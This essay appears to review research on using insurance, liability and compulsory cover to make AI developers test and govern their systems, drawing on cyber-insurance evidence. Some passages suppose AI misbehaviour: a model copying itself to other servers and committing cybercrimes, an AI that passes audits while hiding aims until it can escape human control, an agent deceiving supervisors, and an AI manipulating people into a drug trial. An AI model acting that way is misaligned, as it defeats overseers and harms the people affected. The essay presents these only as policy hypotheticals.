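*Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), by Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, argues that insurers can regulate some risks better than governments can, because their business is collecting information about risk and they lose money or customers if they get it wrong. A shorter version from the Cato Institute describes how insurers charge careful customers less, inspect sites, advise on design and pay for research. Insurers can also reward precautions that protect other people. For example, a Lojack transmitter helps to recover a stolen car, and it also deters thieves from stealing other cars. The owner gains nothing from that deterrence, but an insurer that covers many of the other cars does, and insurers often took 20% off the premium for a car with a transmitter.

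In 2022, Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz disputed the view that insurance makes policyholders safer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes several of their objections. Insurers sometimes set prices too low to win business, or help policyholders avoid liability without making anyone safer. An insurer that pays to make a customer safer may lose that customer to a competitor with a lower price. Abraham and Schwarcz also see a deductible, the first part of a loss that the policyholder pays, as an absence of insurance, so they give insurers little credit when a company is careful only because it still bears part of the loss.

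In *The Dark Side of Insurance* (2023), Ronen Avraham and Ariel Porat suggest that insurers can profit from keeping risks high. When a cyber insurer pays a ransom, for example, it helps fund the next attack, which makes more companies want cyber insurance. Insurers seem more likely to profit this way over decades than within a policy year, when they have already collected the premium and any new claim costs them money.

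Trout tries to explain why insurers succeed in some industries and fail in others. He starts with how careful companies would be without insurance, subtracts the effect of moral hazard, and adds the effect of the insurer's prevention efforts. Insurance makes the world safer only if those efforts outweigh the moral hazard. This can happen only where companies would take too little care without insurance, because an insurer cannot improve on incentives that were already right.

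Trout thinks leading AI developers take too little care for several reasons. They are racing for market share, their competitors benefit from any safety research they pay for, and an accident at one company would damage the reputation of all of them. Their founders also tend to be overconfident, and a disaster could cause more damage than a company could pay for. Trout expects insurers to help most with rare disasters that hurt outsiders, such as a model copying itself to other servers during testing and committing serious cybercrimes. He expects the least help with small accidents that hurt a company's own customers, since they can take their business elsewhere.

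Trout works for AIUC, the specialist AI insurance business, which would benefit if governments accepted his argument. He finished the research before he joined, and AIUC did not pay for it.

### What halving a risk is worth

Suppose an AI company has $1 billion in assets and a 1% chance each year of causing an accident. Better testing would cut that chance to 0.5%. The table shows what the improvement is worth each year, before subtracting the cost of testing. A flat premium stays the same no matter how careful the company is, while a risk-based premium falls with the expected loss. The policy pays for all of an $800 million loss, or for the first $10 billion of a $100 billion loss.

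| | $800 million loss | $100 billion loss |
|---|---|---|
| Worth to the company with no insurance, or with an exclusion | $4 million | $5 million |
| Worth to the company with a flat premium | $0 | $5 million |
| Worth to the company with a risk-based premium | $4 million | $55 million |
| Worth to society | $4 million | $500 million |

For the smaller loss, half a percentage point of $800 million is $4 million. An uninsured company keeps that saving. Under a flat premium, the insurer keeps it, so the company has no financial reason to spend even $1 million on the tests. A risk-based premium returns the saving to the company.

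For the larger loss, the company can lose only the $1 billion it owns and is judgment-proof for the other $99 billion, so halving the risk is worth $5 million to it. It would therefore lose money on a testing programme that did this for $20 million a year, even though the programme would be a bargain for society. Adding $10 billion of risk-based cover would make the programme worthwhile for the company, because the premium would fall by $50 million, but the company would still receive only 11% of the benefit to society.

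The company would not buy that cover voluntarily. The expected loss on $10 billion of cover is $100 million a year, and the policy would mainly benefit the victims, because after a $100 billion disaster the company would lose everything it owned with or without it.

The effect of an exclusion depends on whether the company can afford the loss. If it can, replacing silent cover with an exclusion raises the value of testing from nothing to $4 million, because silent cover works like a flat premium, with no charge for the risk. Replacing risk-based cover with an exclusion leaves the value of testing at $4 million, but the company loses any advice and inspections that came with the policy. For a disaster, an exclusion leaves the company's incentive to take care at the $5 million it would have been anyway, and gives up the chance of raising it to $55 million.

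The $800 million policy is unrealistically large. If the company had $50 million of cover, about the most that specialist AI policies offer, it would still bear $750 million of the loss, and testing would be worth $3.75 million to it even under a flat premium. So AI insurance currently creates little moral hazard for a large company, but it also gives the insurer little influence over the company.

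Contracts can weaken the incentive much more. Halving a 1% yearly chance of the $2 million cold-store accident is worth $10,000 a year. But the contract caps the developer's liability to the maintenance firm at $60,000, so the developer saves at most $300 of that. Insurance cannot give the developer a reason to prevent damages that it will never owe. Weil and Arnold (2025) made this point to a California working group on AI, warning that insurance probably will not work without liability.

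### What cyber insurers required

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent, because its insurers also had to judge fast-changing software with little data. Schwarcz and Wolff conclude in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) that cyber insurers largely failed to make their customers more secure. Schwarcz had also criticised Ben-Shahar and Logue's idea three years earlier.

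Insurers assessed customers with long questionnaires, which often missed how well a company had set up its safeguards. Brokers and customers wanted light checks, and an insurer that demanded more could lose business. Most premiums therefore depended on a company's revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security saw little change in its premium. This is close to the flat premium in the example.

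Ransomware claims rose sharply in 2019 and 2020. Insurers doubled or tripled many premiums and became stricter about security. The broker Marsh identified 12 controls that customers needed, and businesses that lacked any of them were more likely to be refused cover. According to Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*, most insurers talked mainly about three: multifactor authentication (which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code), software that detects attacks on individual devices, and tighter control of administrator accounts.

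Marsh McLennan tested some of these controls by comparing its clients' answers to a security questionnaire with claims from November 2020 to November 2021. For each control, it divided the incident rate among companies without the control by the rate among companies with it. A ratio of 2 means that companies without the control had twice the incident rate.

| Control | Ratio |
|---|---|
| Software that automatically enforces secure settings (hardening) | 5.58 |
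| Central management of administrator rights on each computer | 2.92 |
| Advanced security software on each device | 2.23 |
| A target of fixing high-severity flaws within seven days | 2.19 |
| Practice phishing emails at least once a year | 1.76 |
| MFA for remote logins, administrators and critical data | 1.44 |

On these figures, insurers' favourite controls were useful, but less so than hardening, which had by far the highest ratio. Fewer than a quarter of companies aimed to fix high-severity flaws within a week.

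The ratios are only correlations, however. About 96% of companies used hardening, so the highest ratio compares nearly all of them with a small group that probably neglected other precautions too. Companies that required MFA for administrators had slightly more incidents than the rest, with a ratio of 0.85. A likely explanation is that bigger companies use MFA more and also attract more attackers, since MFA surely did not cause the attacks.

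Another comparison suggests that how a company implements a control matters more than whether it can say it has one. Minutes from the NAIC (2024) describe one study in which multi-factor authentication (MFA) cut break-ins to individual accounts by 99%, and another in which MFA had the weakest association with fewer claims of all the controls examined. Both findings could be true if companies used MFA on most of their accounts and attackers got in through the rest.

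Marsh McLennan's study also cannot show whether insurers' demands made companies safer, because it did not compare the firm's clients with similar uninsured companies. Some clients would have adopted the same controls after reading about ransomware in the news.

Trout (2026) is more optimistic. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, he reports that cyber insurers have begun to scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying on a yearly questionnaire. He also points out that cyber insurance is profitable, with insurers paying out only 32.4% of their premiums in claims in 2017, the year of NotPetya. But an insurer can make money from insecure customers if it charges all of them enough, and Trout accepts that good overall results are weak evidence of how well insurers price each company's risk.

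He also argues that even a crude premium discourages risky growth. If an AI company's premium depends on how widely it deploys its models, deploying them more widely costs more. This would slow growth, but for careful and careless companies alike, and it would not fund any testing.

### Findings that nobody wrote down

An insurer can also reduce its losses by making its customers harder to sue. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed more than 60 people, including lawyers, insurers, regulators and the investigators who work out how a cyberattack happened. American law keeps many communications between lawyers and their clients confidential, and this protection can extend to an investigator the lawyer hires. Lawyers therefore came to run the whole response to many attacks. CrowdStrike said outside lawyers directed 49% of its investigations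 in 2020.

Interviewees said that, as a result, lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements and limited who at the client could see the conclusions. Lawyers frequently refused to share written findings with insurers, and increasingly told investigators not to write a final report at all. The insurer might therefore pay the claim without learning which safeguard had failed, so it could not use that information when setting requirements for the next customer.

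People on several sides of the industry described these practices, though sixty interviews cannot show how common each one was. The practices help to explain why insurers had so little evidence about which controls worked. Insurers were partly responsible, because they had encouraged customers to bring in lawyers early to keep legal costs down.

### Where insurers did better, and worse

Insurers have learned much more from accidents in medicine. The Closed Claims Project collected records of closed malpractice claims against American anaesthetists. A single insurer sees too few deaths to notice a pattern, but the combined records showed which problems recurred. Trout and colleagues report that the resulting best practices helped cause a sharp fall in deaths, and that insurance became more available. Better equipment probably contributed too. Past claims are also a better guide to future accidents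 in anaesthesia than in AI, because AI systems change with every software update while human bodies stay much the same.

Trout cites a more exact measurement from car insurance, an American study of drivers who let their insurers monitor them in return for a possible discount. Safer drivers were more likely to volunteer, but the volunteers also became 30% safer once the monitoring began. A developer that let its insurer monitor its AI agents might respond in the same way, although it would have to share far more sensitive information than a driver does.

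According to research that Trout cites, companies that insured employers against discrimination claims mostly taught them how to avoid being sued, and did much less to make workplaces fairer. An AI insurer could similarly ask for longer disclaimers and a certificate without pushing AI companies to do more testing or alignment work.

Trout proposes making companies liable without proof of fault, which would leave less to dispute in court and make preventing accidents a better investment than fighting claims. His main example is compensation for injured workers. In the 1910s, American states made employers responsible for workplace injuries whether or not they had been careless. This gave insurers good reason to want safer machinery, and they sent in inspectors and safety engineers. Injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, but factories changed in many other ways over those years, so it is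 uncertain how much of the improvement was due to insurers.

### Whether AI insurers have changed anything yet

*Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* (Trout, Dattani and Kvist) argues that insurance already affects how small AI companies build their products, because large customers want proof of insurance and insurers require safeguards before selling it. *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* (Riedenstein, 2025) predicts that exclusions will have a similar effect, and describes consultants who already advise companies to test their systems and keep people in charge of important decisions.

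Both arguments are reasonable, but neither article names a company that changed its tests or delayed a release because an insurer required it. Munich Re examines an AI system and charges according to its error rate, which gives the developer a reason to reduce errors. Showing that this works would require comparing the system before and after the insurer became involved. Until more such evidence is public, the effect of insurance on AI safety is mostly a prediction.

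#### Routine errors and alignment failures

Insurers' tests are best at finding routine errors, such as a chatbot promising the wrong refund, but they could also find some alignment failures. A tester could give the cold store's agent a day of very high electricity prices and see whether it let the temperature rise. This cheap test would have caught the behaviour that spoiled the food.

A system that behaves well only while somebody is checking is a much harder case. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* describes an AI that serves its users faithfully until it has a chance to escape human control. Such a system would avoid attention partly by passing audits. Insurers have no special way to detect this, and Schwarcz and Wolff point out that even experts agree on little about AI safety beyond broad ideas such as audits and testing.

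An insurer may have little reason to fund research into preventing AI disasters. If its policy pays at most $50 million, halving a 1% annual risk of an accident saves it an average of $250,000 a year, whether the accident would cost $50 million or $100 billion. That might pay for a few audits of a refund chatbot, but not for much research into deceptive AI. If the policy excludes disasters, the insurer saves nothing by preventing them.

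#### What exclusions do to deployers

An exclusion gives a deployer a stronger reason to choose a safe model. If the maintenance firm's primary policy included CG 40 47 and its excess cover had a matching exclusion, the firm would bear $1.94 million of the cold store's loss. Halving a 1% yearly risk of that accident would save the firm an expected $9,700 a year. That would justify paying up to 16% more than its current $60,000 subscription for an agent half as likely to fail, though the firm could instead spend the money on a thermostat.

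This effect is weaker if the firm doesn't know about the exclusion, and many businesses believed their existing policies covered AI. It is also weaker if the firm can't tell which agent is safer, which is hard to judge from sales material. And the firm may have too little money for the threat to matter. If it owned only $500,000, halving the risk would be worth $2,500 a year to it, and after an accident its customer would go largely uncompensated.

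Some deployers will respond by using less AI. According to Trout and colleagues, about 60% of business leaders say they have deliberately slowed their use of AI because they worry about errors. This avoids accidents, but it rewards safe developers only if customers can tell which ones are safe. CSIS calls insurers' current approach "regulating by withdrawal", because they are excluding AI instead of setting standards that companies could meet. An exclusion that applied only to untested agents would give developers a much clearer target.

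### Reasons not to test

A company might prefer not to run a test because the report can later help prove that harm was foreseeable. The nearest evidence again comes from cybersecurity. The FAIR Institute's *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* reports that lawyers told Schwarcz and his co-authors they tried to prevent risk assessments that showed glaring weaknesses, for example with red labels. They did this before any attack, when the findings could still have prevented one. AI developers face similar lawsuits and can hire similar lawyers, but this does not prove that they do the same.

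Insurance can discourage AI companies from testing their systems. According to the Cato Institute's article, insurers often accept a customer's answers when they sell a policy and check them only after a claim. If an important answer was false, the insurer can cancel the policy and refuse to pay. A developer that has found a dangerous behaviour in its agent must therefore disclose it and perhaps pay a higher premium, while one that never looked can truthfully say that it knows of no problem. Insurers could avoid this by asking for the results of specified tests instead of a list of known faults.

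In practice, courts often judge negligence by comparing a company with the rest of its industry. A company therefore has a poor defence if it didn't know about a fault because it skipped a test that every careful company runs. Delta's main complaint against CrowdStrike is that trying the update on one computer would have revealed the fault. Developers are more tempted to skip tests that the industry does not yet expect, which include many alignment tests, such as checking whether an agent deceives its supervisors. The first developer to run such a test creates evidence against itself and may also raise the standard for everyone else.

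Trout warns that if the law required proof of negligence, a single insurer covering every developer might prefer to keep the industry's standards low, because a higher standard would make more of its customers liable. Liability without fault would remove most of this problem. A developer would owe the same damages whether or not it had known about the danger, so it would lose less by finding out.

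Reporting laws are another answer. In September 2025 California's governor signed S.B. 53, which requires large AI companies to report the risks of their technology and the safeguards they use. Schwarcz and Wolff prefer this approach to heavier liability, partly because the reports would give insurers and governments data that cyber insurers never had. Trout also welcomes the law. Its penalties are capped at $1 million, even for an incident that kills more than 50 people, so the reports probably matter more than the fines. But companies can report only the risks they have looked for. For cyberattacks, Schwarcz and his co-authors propose giving companies stronger confidentiality for their investigations in exchange for disclosing specified technical evidence, an arrangement that could also suit AI accidents.

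### Compulsory cover

Developers will not voluntarily insure against disasters that could cost more than they own, so Trout wants governments to require it. He warns against requiring every AI business to hold about $100 million of cover, because insurers would compete on price, exclude the worst disasters and learn little. He would instead require only the few most advanced developers to buy at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, such as attacks with biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure. The insurer could not exclude those risks and would need a strong credit rating.

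In the example with the $100 billion disaster, a $2 billion policy priced on risk would raise the company's incentive to halve the danger from $5 million to $15 million, which is still only 3% of the benefit to society. Requiring more cover would help only if insurers were willing to sell it. Insurers told Trout that they might charge 6% to 10% of the limit for a policy of a few hundred million dollars, and he expects the market to fail well before $2 billion. At 6%, $10 billion of cover would cost $600 million a year, more than half of what the company in the example owns.

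Schwarcz and Wolff's objection about pricing also applies here. If insurers cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one, a compulsory premium is only a tax on building AI. Trout replies that insurers can refuse to cover a company that lacks particular safeguards, as cyber insurers did with multi-factor authentication. This is a fair answer for known safeguards, such as protection against instructions hidden in documents, but less so for alignment, where nobody is sure which safeguards would be enough. Trout also acknowledges that relying on private insurers could stop governments from developing their own expertise.

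AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests licensing developers only if they issue catastrophe bonds. Investors would charge more to developers they thought dangerous, but they would know even less about a model's behaviour than an insurer that had tested it.

### A mutual, and limits on captives

Trout would prefer the compulsory cover to come from a mutual whose members are the leading AI developers. The mutual could borrow their engineers to inspect models, and could pay for safety research that all of them would use. Each member would help pay for the others' accidents, so each would have a reason to object to another member's recklessness. If the developers refused to set up a mutual, Trout would have the government make insurers provide the cover jointly, probably at higher prices.

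Trout's main precedent is nuclear power, where one mutual and one joint insurer share the work of insuring plants. Serious safety incidents at American plants have fallen by more than 90%, and Trout credits insurers with a good part of the decline. It is hard to know how much they contributed, because government inspectors were in the plants too. AI companies also compete much more fiercely than most electricity companies. A developer may not want a competitor's engineers to examine its next model, and might suspect them of using safety as an excuse to delay it.

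A mutual with a handful of members would also struggle to pay for a disaster, especially if it drove away the members' customers and investors. Competition law is a smaller obstacle, because a federal statute exempts insurers from much of it, as long as the mutual does not exclude companies arbitrarily.

A rich developer could avoid outside insurers by using a captive, an insurance company that it owns and that covers only the developer itself. Google and Microsoft already have captives. Trout would not let captives satisfy the insurance requirement, because a captive is unlikely to challenge its owner and does nothing to reduce races or overconfidence. He also worries that smaller developers would face very high prices if the largest ones left the market.

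The case against captives is weaker if the only concern is that developers have too little to lose. A captive that really held $2 billion of its parent's money would put that money at risk. The parent would then have the same extra $10 million incentive to halve the danger as under a perfectly priced policy, and nobody would have to measure how careful it was. But there would be no outside opinion of the danger, which matters a great deal if the people running the company are too optimistic. A compromise would be to allow captives for part of the cover and require an independent insurer, with access to the company's test results, for the rest.

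### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil would make developers pay for disasters that nearly happened. He imagines an AI that runs a drug trial and manipulates people into joining it, and some of them suffer severe side effects. Ordinary damages would compensate those people. Weil would add punitive damages because the same kind of misbehaviour in a more capable system could have caused a catastrophe too large for any company to pay for. This way, the developer would pay for the risk it took while it still had the money.

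The proposal depends on how many near misses there are. Suppose the most a court can collect from a company is $1 billion. If there are 100 near misses for every $100 billion disaster, awards of $1 billion each would add up to the full harm. With only 10 near misses, the awards would add up to $10 billion, and the company would still be ignoring 90% of the harm.

Courts would find these awards hard to calculate because they would have to estimate the chance and size of a disaster that did not happen, using evidence that experts dispute. Weil recognises this and wants safety researchers to develop better methods. The awards could also discourage testing and reporting, since a company that expects to pay heavily for a near miss has a strong reason to describe it as an ordinary bug. Weil's proposal would therefore work better alongside a duty to report serious incidents.

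In *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) describes other weaknesses. Developers might move to countries with milder laws, and competitors would still benefit from safety research they hadn't paid for. The most serious problem is that some dangers may give no warning. An AI that hid its aims until it could act on them might cause no near misses, so there would be nothing to punish before the disaster. If that is likely, Weil thinks governments may have to approve advanced models before release, as they do new drugs.
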